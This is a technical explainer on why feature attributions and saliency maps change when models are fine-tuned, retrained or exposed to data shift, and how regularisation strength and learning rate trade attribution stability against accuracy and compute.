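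1. Apply the old model to the new data. If its loss changes by at most L for each unit that an input moves, its loss on D₂ is at most its loss on D₁ plus L·d.
2. Fine-tuning lowers the loss on D₂ to its minimum, at θ₂. Near the minimum, the loss is shaped roughly like a bowl. A weight-decay term γ‖θ‖² makes the bowl curve upwards at a rate of at least 2γ in every direction, so the loss at θ₁ is at least γ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖² above the minimum.
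3. Combine the two:

γ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖² ≤ L·d + (loss of θ₁ on D₁ − loss of θ₂ on D₂)

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √(L·d/γ) + C

C is small if each model fits its own data about equally well.

Without weight decay, the bound is infinite. This fits the earlier toy model with two identical features, where weight decay is the only part of the loss that fixes how the model divides its weight between them. Raising γ from 0.001 to 0.01 divides the first term of the bound by √10, or about 3.2.

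The proof assumes that the loss includes weight decay and is locally quadratic, and that each dataset has a single best θ. Deep networks violate the last assumption, because swapping two hidden units gives different parameters but the same function. This is less of a problem in fine-tuning, which starts close to the old solution.

A bigger concern is that the distance d compares inputs but not labels. City-centre flats fell in price during the pandemic although the flats themselves stayed the same, so d is 0 for them. The old model's loss still jumps, so the first step no longer holds. The bound therefore covers covariate shift but not changes in the relation between features and labels.

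### From new parameters to new gradients

Averaged over inputs, the change in the gradient satisfies

‖∇f(x; θ₂) − ∇f(x; θ₁)‖ ≤ Λ · ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖

where Λ is the average rate at which the input gradient changes as the parameters move from θ₁ to θ₂. In a linear model the gradient is the parameter vector itself, so Λ is 1. In a two-layer model f = w₂·w₁·x, the gradient is w₂·w₁, and a change of 0.1 in w₁ changes it by 0.1·w₂. Large weights therefore amplify the effect of an update.

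For a network with one hidden layer, normally distributed inputs and a smooth activation, Meyer and colleagues derive

Λ ≤ ‖θ‖ + B·φ(θ)

with the right-hand side averaged along the path from θ₁ to θ₂. B is the fastest rate at which a unit's slope can change, which is β/4 for softplus and unlimited for ReLU. To get φ(θ), multiply the weights along each path from an input through a hidden unit to the output, and take the square root of the sum of the squared products. (The published proof drops a factor of about √d from the last term, where d is now the number of features. This affects the size of the bound but not which choices reduce it.)

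According to the theory, gradients are more stable when the shift is smaller, weight decay is stronger, the activation is smoother and the model is less sensitive to its inputs. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units have identical gradients, even if their parameters are far apart. Meyer and colleagues present the bounds as a source of qualitative predictions, not numerical estimates.

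### Experiments on tabular data

They tested the predictions on three datasets, using networks with five layers of 50 units. The WHO data have 18 features for predicting whether a country's life expectancy is above the global median. The original dataset stops before 2012, and the shifted one adds the later years. HELOC has 23 features of loan applicants, and Adult has six features for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. For HELOC and Adult, the shift is random noise in the training inputs.

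The WHO results below are averages over ten trials. The retrained networks started from the same random initialisation as the originals.

| Network | Weight decay | Parameter change, fine-tuned | Parameter change, retrained | Gradient change, fine-tuned | Gradient change, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 1.69 | 3.97 | 0.201 | 0.295 |
| ReLU | 0.001 | 1.53 | 3.50 | 0.122 | 0.150 |
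| ReLU | 0.01 | 0.95 | 1.79 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.001 | 1.37 | 2.60 | 0.096 | 0.102 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 0.001 | 1.23 | 1.97 | 0.070 | 0.076 |

Weight decay and softplus both reduce the changes, as predicted. Weight decay does so even with ReLU, where the second bound does not apply.

The case for fine-tuning over retraining is weaker. Fine-tuning roughly halves the parameter change, but at a weight decay of 0.001 it reduces the gradient change by only 6% to 19%, and at 0.01 the gradients change less with retraining. Training length also confounds the comparison, because Meyer and colleagues trained the original networks in the fine-tuning experiment for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data) to reach a true minimum, compared with 80 in the retraining experiment.

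Fine-tuning has another advantage that this comparison leaves out, which is that it needs no new random initialisation.

### How much of the effect is just smaller gradients?

Weight decay shrinks the weights, which shrinks the gradients. In a network with five hidden layers, the input gradient is a product of six weight matrices and the slopes of the units. Halving every weight therefore divides the gradient by 2⁶ = 64, provided the same units stay active. The distance between the gradients before and after retraining also falls by a factor of 64, even if the ranking of the features is as unstable as before.

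Such rescaling does not change scores based on signs and ranks, so these scores can separate the two effects. The next table lists them for the input gradients of the retrained WHO networks. The scores match the paper's results for the top three features.

| Network | Gradient change | Sign agreement | Consistent direction | Signed-set agreement | Test accuracy, old and new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
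| ReLU, weight decay 0 | 0.295 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 93.3%, 93.7% |
| ReLU, 0.001 | 0.150 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 93.9%, 93.7% |
| ReLU, 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 93.4%, 92.5% |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.102 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 92.9%, 93.2% |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 0.076 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 91.5%, 92.6% |

Raising the weight decay from 0 to 0.001 halves the gradient change but hardly affects the other scores, so most of that improvement probably just reflects smaller gradients. Raising it to 0.01 has a real benefit, but a much smaller one than the roughly 100-fold fall in gradient change suggests. The share of cases with the same signed top three features rises only from 19% to 30%.

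The network using softplus with β = 5 does better than the one with heavy weight decay on all three agreement scores, although its gradient change is 25 times as large. Raw gradient distance is therefore a poor basis for choosing between the two. Dividing it by the length of the old gradient would be a fairer test, but the paper doesn't report those lengths.

At the same weight decay, test accuracy is lower with softplus than with ReLU, by 2.4 points for the old model and 1.1 points for the new one.

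Even in the best row, 61% of cases get a different signed set of top three features after the update. Direction consistency is more encouraging, at 97%. An applicant told to raise their income might find that income is no longer among the top three reasons, but income would rarely have started to count in the opposite direction.

### Why SmoothGrad scores so well

Changing the explainer made far more difference than changing the training. These are the signed-set agreement scores for the top five features, for ReLU networks with a weight decay of 0.001:

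| Dataset | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| HELOC | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Adult | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.32 |

On HELOC, if a bank used the plain gradient to list five reasons for each applicant, the list would change for 99% of applicants, compared with 10% if it used SmoothGrad. Adult is an easier test because it has only six features.

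However, Meyer and colleagues did not measure fidelity, and SmoothGrad can gain stability by blurring the differences between applicants, as in the earlier income threshold example. A bank should therefore compare SmoothGrad's fidelity with that of the average-attribution baseline before relying on SmoothGrad.

SmoothGrad's failures are also more severe than they appear from the average. On HELOC, sign agreement for the top five is 0.94. The 90% of applicants whose signed set is unchanged score 1, so the other 10% must average (0.94 − 0.90)/0.10 = 0.4. When an applicant's list changes, about three of the five reasons change on average.

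### A procedure for updates

The evidence supports the following procedure, though some parts have better support than others:

1. **Check new labelled data first.** If the relation between the features and the outcome has changed, the attributions should change too.
2. **Settle the activation and weight decay before training the first model.** The experiments used the same settings for the old and new networks. Switching from ReLU to softplus during an update would itself change the model and its attributions.
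3. **Use the largest weight decay that does no harm.** Raise it until validation accuracy starts to fall, and judge the benefit by signed-set agreement or consistent direction. Check the predicted probabilities as well, because smaller outputs can make a classifier underconfident without affecting its accuracy.
4. **Fine-tune from the old parameters.** If retraining is unavoidable, save and reuse the original initialisation.
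5. **Keep the learning rate low, and stop once validation accuracy levels off.** Each extra step gives the new model another chance to move away from the old one.
6. **Compare the old and new reasons for recent applicants.** Send a correction to anyone whose advice no longer holds.

The advice about learning rates and epochs comes from retraining experiments on HELOC. Gradients became less stable with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or longer training of the original network. The retrained network was most similar to the original after about 20 epochs, whether the original had trained for 20 epochs or 60. In the 60-epoch case, the similarity then declined.

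Part of this effect comes from the shared initialisation. Two networks that start from the same point and barely train will have nearly the same gradients, even if they have learned nothing. With different initialisations, short training may not help at all, because each network stays near its own starting point.

The theory does not apply to tree models, which many banks use, and the preliminary results for them are mixed. On HELOC, random forests generally had more stable explanations than single decision trees. For XGBoost, which builds each tree to correct the errors of earlier ones, stronger regularisation made SHAP explanations more stable but had no predictable effect on LIME explanations.

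### When attributions settle on a shortcut

In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) tested whether fine-tuning can be stopped when the attributions stop changing, instead of by watching validation accuracy. He used two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM. One task was to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and the other was to decide whether a sentence answers a question. After each of five epochs, he computed gradient × input for the words of the same 500 examples. The drift D at an epoch is 1 minus the rank correlation between that epoch's scores and the previous epoch's, ignoring signs.

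The stabilisation point is the first epoch t for which

(D_t + D_{t+1})/2 ≤ median of all the drifts in the run

The formula gave epoch 3 in every run, but it nearly guarantees that result. Five epochs give four drifts, D₂ to D₅. If they fall steadily, their median is (D₃ + D₄)/2, which is also the two-epoch average starting at epoch 3. Drifts of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and drifts of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 both give epoch 3, even though the attributions in the second run are still changing a great deal. A fixed threshold, such as the drift between two runs that differ only in their seed, would be more informative.

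Dhayalkar's experiment with a planted shortcut is more useful. Dhayalkar added an artificial word that indicated the label to the start of each training example with probability 0.8, but did not add it to the validation examples. The share of attribution on the planted word peaked near epoch 3. Someone who chose the "stable" checkpoint would have picked the model at about the time it relied most on the shortcut.

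The planted shortcut words lowered the best validation accuracy by 1.3 to 4.4 points compared with the runs without them. In practice this drop would be hard to notice, because there is no clean run for comparison and an ordinary validation set would contain the same shortcut as the training data. Tracking the share of attribution on a suspicious word can then reveal the problem earlier than accuracy does, provided somebody knows which word to suspect.

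### Chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning

A low learning rate doesn't guarantee steady attributions either. In *When Fine-Tuning Changes the Evidence*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) studied a common way to adapt image networks to medical scans. It first trains only a new final layer on top of a frozen pretrained network, then trains all the layers at a lower learning rate, in this case a tenth of the original.

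The task was to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. Elangovan and Ting give the details in their related paper on model–method pairs. They compared saliency maps from epoch 8, before unfreezing, with maps from epoch 19. To keep corrected mistakes out of the comparison, they used only the 2,430 test images, out of 3,354, that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs.

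The centre of the maps moved by only 9% to 14% of the image diagonal on average, but other measures showed larger changes. Overlap is the shared area of the highlighted regions divided by their combined area, and correlation compares the maps pixel by pixel:

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Correlation, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
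| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.506 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.386 |

The choice of metric matters more than the choice of attribution method. Under both methods, the network with the highest overlap has the lowest correlation, and ResNet50V2, which Elangovan and Ting describe as universally unstable, has the highest correlation.

One possible reason is that a region counts as highlighted if it exceeds 20% of the map's maximum, so the highlighted region of a diffuse map can cover most of the image. Two random regions that each cover 80% of an image have an overlap of 0.67. Two diffuse maps can therefore have high overlap even if their peaks are in different places.

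The averages weight rare diseases more heavily, so tuberculosis gets 53% of the weight despite making up only 4% of the test images. Without this weighting, InceptionV3's lead over DenseNet201 under LayerCAM shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019.

InceptionV3's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, also rose from 0.77 to 0.97 between the two checkpoints. Some of the change in its maps may therefore reflect better features, even on images it had already classified correctly. DenseNet201's F1 score stayed near 0.94, so its maps are a better test of whether explanations change while performance stays the same. Those maps still changed, with an overlap of about 0.7 and a correlation of about 0.35.

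A hospital that wants steadier Grad-CAM maps could update only the final layer. The frozen layers would then produce the same feature maps for each image as before, so Grad-CAM could change only through the weights it assigns to those feature maps. Updating only that layer also limits what the network can learn from new data, and Elangovan and Ting did not test this approach.

### Old explanations for a new fraud detector

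A bank that can't recompute all its explanations after a model update may want to know how wrong the old ones are. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* tested this on card transactions. It trained an isolation forest on the earliest 60% of the data and divided the rest into four time windows. For each window, it retrained a forest on all the data up to that point and checked whether explanations from the original forest still identified the features that mattered.

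Replacing the top five features from the new forest's own explanation with typical values changed the forest's score by 3.6% to 4.1%. Replacing the top five from the old explanation changed it by 2.7% to 3.0%, and replacing five random features changed it by about 0.2%. By this measure, the old explanations were 72% to 77% as faithful as the new ones. That is far better than chance, but an institution that must describe its current decisions accurately should recompute its explanations.

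The gap was about the same after one window as after four, which suggests that drift may not cause much of it. Isolation forests choose their splits at random, so two forests trained on the same data would also differ, and an explanation of one would be less faithful to the other. Training a second forest on the original data with a new seed would show how much fidelity is lost without any shift.

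The study's other evidence that drift damages explanations, the 9.1% fall in fidelity for the fixed forest, has a similar weakness. A forest trained only on the last window also had 5.6% lower fidelity there than in the first window. Drift since training can't explain that difference, so the last window probably contains transactions that are harder to explain with five features.

Detection deteriorated much more than the explanations did. Between the first and last windows, the fixed forest's F1 score fell by 24%, and the area under its precision–recall curve, which summarizes how well it ranks fraud above legitimate transactions, fell by 46%. Yet the study found no concept drift, also called concept shift.

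The two findings are compatible. An isolation forest flags unusual transactions without using the fraud labels. If honest customers start to behave in new ways, their transactions look unusual too, and the forest gets worse at finding fraud even though fraud has not changed. The fraud rate also fell from 4.3% to 3.8%, which somewhat lowers the precision–recall score even for a detector that is no worse.

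The failure to detect concept drift is not strong evidence that there was none. One test trained a classifier to distinguish old transactions from new ones, and checked whether adding the fraud labels improved it. The classifier was about 70% accurate. Only about 4% of transactions are fraudulent, so even if the labels had let it date every fraud correctly, its accuracy would have risen by little more than 1 point. The better evidence is that a separate classifier trained on the fraud labels performed about as well in the later windows as in the training period.

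The bank cannot infer from steady attributions that its model still performs well, because the fixed forest's feature rankings mostly persisted while its detection score nearly halved. Changed attributions alone do not show whether a model's decisions have become less reliable either, as *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) found for fixed classifiers. At one new hospital, DenseNet-121's maps became less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings, while those of a vision transformer became more concentrated overall.

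When attributions change after an update, looking for the cause in the new training data can help decide whether to accept the change. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) does this for a language model that learned from fine-tuning to recommend delay in medical emergencies. Comparing the model's internal features before and after fine-tuning showed that it used several concepts related to acute symptoms less. Comparing gradients then traced the behaviour to fine-tuning examples that recommended delay for urgent symptoms. A bank could use a simpler method, such as repeating the update without one batch of new loans at a time and checking whether income becomes the main reason again. If a single batch with faulty credit scores is responsible, the bank should correct the data before changing its advice to anyone.

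## Choosing the strength of regularisation against accuracy and cost

Most of the training methods covered so far add a penalty to the loss, and the team has to choose its weight, λ. If λ is too small, the attributions stay as unstable as they are without the penalty, and if it is too large, the network can keep the penalty low by producing outputs that don't depend on the data. The best value depends on how much accuracy the users can give up and how many training runs the team can do.

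### A selection procedure

The procedure needs labelled data from several sources, such as hospitals or camera locations. The team reserves one source for the final test and keeps at least one other out of training to measure the effects of a shift.

1. Tune ordinary training first, with λ = 0. Otherwise a gain may only show that the baseline had a poor learning rate.
2. Before looking at any results, write down the lowest acceptable accuracy on shifted data (the accuracy floor).
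3. Sweep λ over 0 and a few values a factor of 10 apart, such as 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Train each setting with at least three seeds.
4. Measure accuracy, stability and fidelity on the held-out shifted source, and plot all three against λ with one point per seed.
5. Discard every setting below the floor, then every dominated setting. A setting is dominated if another one is at least as good on every measure, including cost, and better on at least one.
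6. Choose among the rest according to what people do with the explanations.
7. Repeat the search with new seeds. If a different λ wins, the differences are probably noise, and the cheapest setting is a reasonable choice.
8. Evaluate the chosen setting once on the final source.

Searching for the regularisation strength λ can take far more training time than the final run. Testing five values with three seeds each requires 15 runs, and if the penalty quadruples training time, they take as long as 60 runs without it.

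A sweep by Jiao and colleagues for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-100 shows how to discard dominated settings:

| λ | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.60% | 0.14 | 0.450 |
| 0.01 | 93.46% | 0.29 | 0.705 |
| 0.1 | 93.32% | 0.27 | 0.684 |
| 0.5 | 93.16% | 0.27 | 0.641 |
| 1 | 92.82% | 0.34 | 0.706 |

A setting of λ = 0.01 beats 0.1 and 0.5 on all three measures. If accuracy must be at least 93%, 0.01 is the natural choice. If 92.5% is enough, λ = 1 also qualifies and has the highest stability. Jiao and colleagues prefer 0.1, partly because its maps point to the object slightly more often, but that does not measure fidelity.

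This sweep covers only part of the procedure, because it tests flipped images from the training distribution and has no error bars. Accuracy at λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1 differs by seven images out of 5,000. Stability rises, falls and rises again as λ grows, which looks like noise.

Noise also affects whether a setting meets the floor. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, point out that the setting with the best measured score may be ahead by chance. They instead test whether each candidate's true performance could still miss the requirement, and correct for the number of candidates. They study settings chosen after training, but the same test works for a handful of finished networks.

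Suppose a team tests seven networks, requires at least 80% accuracy, and accepts a 5% risk of approving any network below that floor. A network then needs a measured accuracy of about 82.2% on 2,000 held-out images, or 84.4% on 500. The guarantee holds only for new data that resemble the held-out images.

### Why the final test data must stay out of the search

Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and each measured accuracy has a standard error of 1 point. The setting with the highest measured accuracy will on average look 1.9 points better than it is. If the baseline was tested at only one setting, the comparison will show a gain that does not exist.

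Choosing λ on the test distribution biases the results even without noise. If the photographs from a new location are foggy, the search will find the λ that suits fog. The final score then shows what a team could achieve if it already had labelled photographs from that location. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activity from sensors, calls this information leakage and warns that it makes results optimistic.

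In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much choosing settings on test data raises accuracy on NICO++, a collection of photographs with different backgrounds. Accuracy on three unseen backgrounds averaged 74.3% when they chose settings on data like the training data, and 75.5% when they chose them separately on each test background. This 1.3-point gain from test-data leakage is as large as ALIGN's whole advantage over ERM in the cross-domain VLCS test. Choosing a single setting for all three backgrounds cut the gain by 42%. On another group of test domains, the gain was only 0.07 points.

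*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares two legitimate ways to choose settings. One pools held-out examples from all the training sources. The other leaves out one source at a time, trains on the rest, and averages the accuracy on the missing sources. The paper also repeats the entire search three times with new seeds, data splits and candidate settings, because a method can win through a lucky search.

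Validating on held-out sources does not reliably find better settings, even though it seems closer to a real shift. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) tested a rule that shortlists 16 settings by pooled validation, then picks the one with the best and steadiest accuracy on held-out sources. Over 14 new domains, the rule gained 0.10 points over pooled validation alone, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to 0.96. It did better on five domains and worse on nine. Held-out sources still keep the final score from being inflated, but choosing λ on them may not give the best value for the next hospital.

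A team that already has labelled scans from the new hospital should use some of them to choose λ, as long as it keeps others, preferably from different patients, for the final test.

### Seven training strategies compared

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, provide the most direct comparison of accuracy, stability and cost. They trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with seven strategies:

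- Plain training uses a cautious learning rate and no penalty.
- Smoothing before training replaces ReLU with softplus in ResNet-50 and with GELU, another smooth activation, in the transformer.
- Smoothing after training makes the same replacement in the finished plain network.
- Explicit curvature regularisation adds λ times the squared length of the input gradient of the correct class's log-probability.
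- Adversarial training also minimises the loss on perturbed images.
- Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) minimises the loss under the worst small change to the network's weights.
- Implicit curvature regularisation is plain training with a much larger learning rate.

For ResNet-50, the large learning rate was 0.5 and the small one was 0.005. The transformer became unstable when all its layers used the same large rate, so its final layer used a tenth of the other layers' rate.

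The sensitivity score comes from a search for the perturbation δ that turns the attribution furthest:

sensitivity = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ 2·sin(α/2) − γ·(change in log-probabilities) ]

α is the angle between the attributions before and after, and γ is 0.0001. A score of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36°, and 0.10 to about 6°. Because the score depends only on the angle, training can't improve it merely by shrinking the network's gradients, as it could with raw gradient distances.

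The table gives the results for the input gradient. Compute is relative to plain training, and the figures for adversarial training and SAM are estimated from the number of passes through the network.

| Strategy | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 77% ± 3 | 0.61 ± 0.5 | 67% ± 1 | 0.11 ± 0.1 | 1 |
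| Smoothing before training | 75% ± 5 | 0.10 ± 0.2 | 63% ± 2 | 0.07 ± 0.0 | 1 |
| Smoothing after training | 10% ± 0 | 0.00 ± 0.0 | 59% ± 1 | 0.06 ± 0.0 | 1 |
| Explicit regularisation | 84% ± 3 | 0.11 ± 0.3 | 74% ± 2 | 0.08 ± 0.1 | about 4 |
| Adversarial training | 78% ± 2 | 0.21 ± 0.3 | 68% ± 1 | 0.08 ± 0.0 | about 2 |
| SAM | 79% ± 4 | 0.30 ± 0.5 | 66% ± 2 | 0.10 ± 0.1 | about 2 |
| Large learning rate | 83% ± 2 | 0.10 ± 0.2 | 73% ± 1 | 0.07 ± 0.0 | 1 |

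The ± values for sensitivity describe the spread over 500 images, so the standard error of each mean is small, and sampling variation among images doesn't explain the difference between 0.61 and 0.10. But the spread doesn't show how much the means would change with a new training seed.

The spread also shows that some images score much worse than the mean. For the large learning rate, the unrounded standard deviation is 0.24, more than twice the mean. The mean and standard deviation would be about the same as those reported if 15% of the images scored 0.68 (an angle of 40°) and the rest scored 0. A team should check the worst images as well as the average.

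Replacing ReLU with softplus (β = 1) after training reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to chance, which is 10% for ten classes. At an input of 0, softplus returns 0.69 while ReLU returns 0, and this error accumulates over the layers. Dombrowski and colleagues originally proposed using the smoothed copy only for explanations. The original network would then still make the predictions, at 77% accuracy, but a copy with chance accuracy can hardly explain them. A larger β would keep the copy closer to the original network.

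Adversarial training may be more effective than its result suggests. For ResNet-50, the training perturbations were at most 0.0001 in size, while the evaluation attack allowed perturbations of up to 1. Mehrpanah and colleagues favoured accuracy when they tuned each method, and stronger adversarial training would probably have lowered both sensitivity and accuracy.

### A worked selection

Suppose a team needs a ResNet-50 with at least 80% accuracy. Only explicit regularisation (84%) and the large learning rate (83%) meet this requirement. Their sensitivities, 0.11 and 0.10, are statistically indistinguishable, but explicit regularisation needs four times as much compute as the large learning rate. If the team can use at most twice the compute of plain training, it has to choose the large learning rate. Otherwise, the choice depends on whether an uncertain one-point gain in accuracy justifies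 the extra compute.

The floor is needed because dominance alone would not rule out the useless network. Smoothing after training has the lowest sensitivity, so no other strategy dominates it. The large learning rate dominates plain training, smoothing before training, adversarial training and SAM.

No version of ViT-B/16 reaches the 80% accuracy floor, so the team should use another architecture, more data or pretrained weights rather than lower the floor after disappointing results. With a floor of 70% set in advance, the same two strategies would remain, but they have less to improve on ViT-B/16 because plain training already has a sensitivity of only 0.11.

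Even the ResNet-50 choice is provisional. Mehrpanah and colleagues did not measure fidelity or test on shifted data, and their selection and reported accuracy both rely on validation data, so the accuracies may be slightly optimistic. The ranking also changes with the dataset, as these sensitivities show:

| Strategy | Imagenette, ResNet-50 | STL-10, ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
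| Plain training | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Smoothing before training | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Explicit regularisation | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial training | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| SAM | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Large learning rate | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

A large learning rate is a sensible first thing to try because it made attributions less sensitive on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced sensitivity further, while explicit regularisation made attributions more sensitive than plain training did.

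### Why a large learning rate might lower curvature

Gradient descent can't settle in a valley that is too narrow for its steps. If the loss is cθ²/2, each step with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηc, so training diverges when the curvature c exceeds 2/η. Earlier work found a similar limit for stochastic gradient descent near a minimum:

tr(G_θ) ≤ 2/η

G_θ approximates the curvature of the loss with respect to the parameters, and tr(G_θ) is the sum of its diagonal entries. The limit is 400 for η = 0.005 and 4 for η = 0.5.

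Attributions depend on curvature with respect to the input, so the argument needs a link between the two. In the tiny network f = v·w·x, the input gradient is vw and the gradient with respect to w is vx. Therefore

(∂f/∂x)² = (w²/x²) · (∂f/∂w)²

A network that reacts weakly to changes in its weights also reacts weakly to changes in its input, unless the weights are large compared with the signal. For deeper networks, the corresponding bound on the largest input curvature is, on average over the data,

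λ_max(G_x) ≤ tr(G_θ)/c(x) ≤ 2/(η·c(x))

where c(x) grows with the strength of the signal in each layer relative to the weights. If c(x) stays the same, raising the learning rate a hundredfold makes this limit a hundred times lower.

The proposition assumes that training is stable and close to convergence, that the loss is twice differentiable, and that c(x) does not fall as the learning rate rises. Mehrpanah and colleagues checked the last assumption on a three-layer network for handwritten digits. They warn that the relationship may not hold early in training or with adaptive optimisers, which many people use for transformers.

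The proof also has a gap, because lowering the upper limit on curvature does not guarantee lower curvature. With c(x) = 1, a network trained at the small rate could have a curvature of 1, far below its limit of 400, while one trained at the large rate has a curvature of 3, just below its limit of 4. The proof relies on curvature getting closer to its limit as the learning rate grows, which counts against the conclusion. In practice, parameter curvature tends to stay close to 2/η, which makes the conclusion plausible. Because of this gap, and because the approximation G_x leaves out the jumps in slope at ReLU corners, the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

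### Why attention maps often don't benefit

The softmax in a transformer makes each token's attention weights sum to 1. The more concentrated these weights can become, the further an attacker can move them. With two image patches and no restriction, the weights can go from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. If neither weight can exceed 0.8, the largest possible change is from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8), a distance of 0.85. If the weights must be equal, they can't change at all.

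The usual measure of concentration is entropy, which is highest when all the attention weights are equal. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the largest possible change in an attention map shrinks as the minimum attainable entropy rises. Large learning rates tend to increase the parameters that produce the attention scores, which lowers this minimum. Raising the learning rate can therefore make input gradients steadier but attention maps less steady. The theorem limits only how much change an attacker could cause, so the actual effect has to be measured in experiments.

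Five attention-based attributions were tested on ViT-B/16. Rollout and flow are two ways of tracing attention through the layers. The methods in the last two columns replace the softmax with a "kernelised" version that does not force the weights to sum to 1.

| Attribution | Softmax, plain training | Softmax, large learning rate | Kernelised, plain training | Kernelised, large learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
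| Last layer's attention | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Mean over layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

With softmax, the large learning rate nearly tripled the sensitivity of rollout and doubled that of flow. These numbers are not comparable with those for input gradients, because the attack took more and larger steps. The plain network's average entropy was 5.26, when the maximum was 5.27, so its attention was almost uniform and carried little information. Its low sensitivity scores are therefore not an advantage. The large learning rate lowered the entropy to 5.03, which is like spreading attention evenly over 153 patches instead of 192.

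Kernelised attention lets the large learning rate help with three of the five attributions, but the last layer's maps are still more sensitive than with softmax. The benefit appeared only with the GELU activation, and switching to kernelised attention rules out using existing pretrained weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues use kernelised attention to test their theory and do not present it as a finished remedy.

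The failure does not occur in every case. On CIFAR-10, with a small softmax transformer, the large learning rate lowered the last layer's sensitivity from 0.91 to 0.00, while rollout's sensitivity rose from 0.70 to 0.77. Results for gradients don't carry over to attention maps, so a team that shows users attention maps has to measure those maps.

### Does stability cost accuracy?

There is evidence that regularising for stable attributions lowers accuracy. RAR lowered it on all four of its datasets, and the defences that Hahnemann and colleagues tested lowered it by 5 to 22 points. There is also evidence that regularisation can improve both stability and accuracy. Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning raised accuracy on familiar and shifted images, DRE raised it on unseen camera locations in its original tests, and explicit regularisation raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 77% to 84%.

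If ordinary training finds the lowest possible training loss, adding a penalty can't lower it further. This limit applies only to the training data, but accuracy on new data can rise if the penalty prevents overfitting or the use of a spurious feature. Whether accuracy rises depends on the baseline and the test data.

On Imagenette, the benefit of explicit regularisation depends heavily on the baseline. The 83% network comes from plain training with a large learning rate, so a team tuning the learning rate for accuracy would have found it without considering attributions. Compared with that network, explicit regularisation improves accuracy by 1 point instead of 7, does not improve stability, and takes four times the computation. The comparison is incomplete because Mehrpanah and colleagues ran explicit regularisation only at the lower learning rate, which they chose partly because several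 of the other methods fail at higher ones.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the same pattern in research on distribution shift. Their carefully tuned ERM reached 85.7% accuracy on PACS and 77.4% on VLCS, while the best published results they knew of were 84.5% and 75.9%.

Regularisation has more room to improve a network trained from scratch on a small dataset such as Imagenette than a pretrained network, which already has useful features that further training can damage. Yu and colleagues trained only the last layer of a pretrained ResNet-50 on Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in four styles. Accuracy on unseen styles was 67.9%, compared with 65.5% when they fine-tuned the whole network. When the pretraining had not used labels, training only the last layer gave 43.4% and fine-tuning the whole network gave 57.3%. A penalty can therefore seem to improve accuracy under shift merely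 by holding the network close to its pretrained weights. Fine-tuning at a lower learning rate, or with most layers frozen, is a control for this that needs little compute.

Regularisation can lower accuracy on one test set and raise it on another. Suppose a classifier that uses only the animal is right 90% of the time everywhere, and one that uses only the background is right 95% of the time on familiar photographs but 50% at a new location. Switching from the background to the animal lowers accuracy by 5 points on familiar photographs and raises it by 40 at the new location. In tests by Jiao and colleagues, R2ET lowered a pretrained transformer's accuracy by 4.3 points on ImageNet and 6.3 on ImageNet-A, but raised it by 1.9 on generated pictures. Jiao and colleagues' own method raised accuracy on ImageNet but slightly lowered it on ImageNet-100.

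Defences against strong attacks usually reduce accuracy on data similar to the training set. Milder regularisation may improve it, especially if the baseline is undertrained or poorly tuned, but these gains tend to shrink as the baseline improves.

The Imagenette comparison doesn't show what happens under natural shift, because its main score measures sensitivity to an attack. In a further test with random noise on ResNet-50, the large learning rate lowered the sensitivity of input gradients from 0.23 to 0.15 but raised that of Grad-CAM from 0.01 to 0.05.

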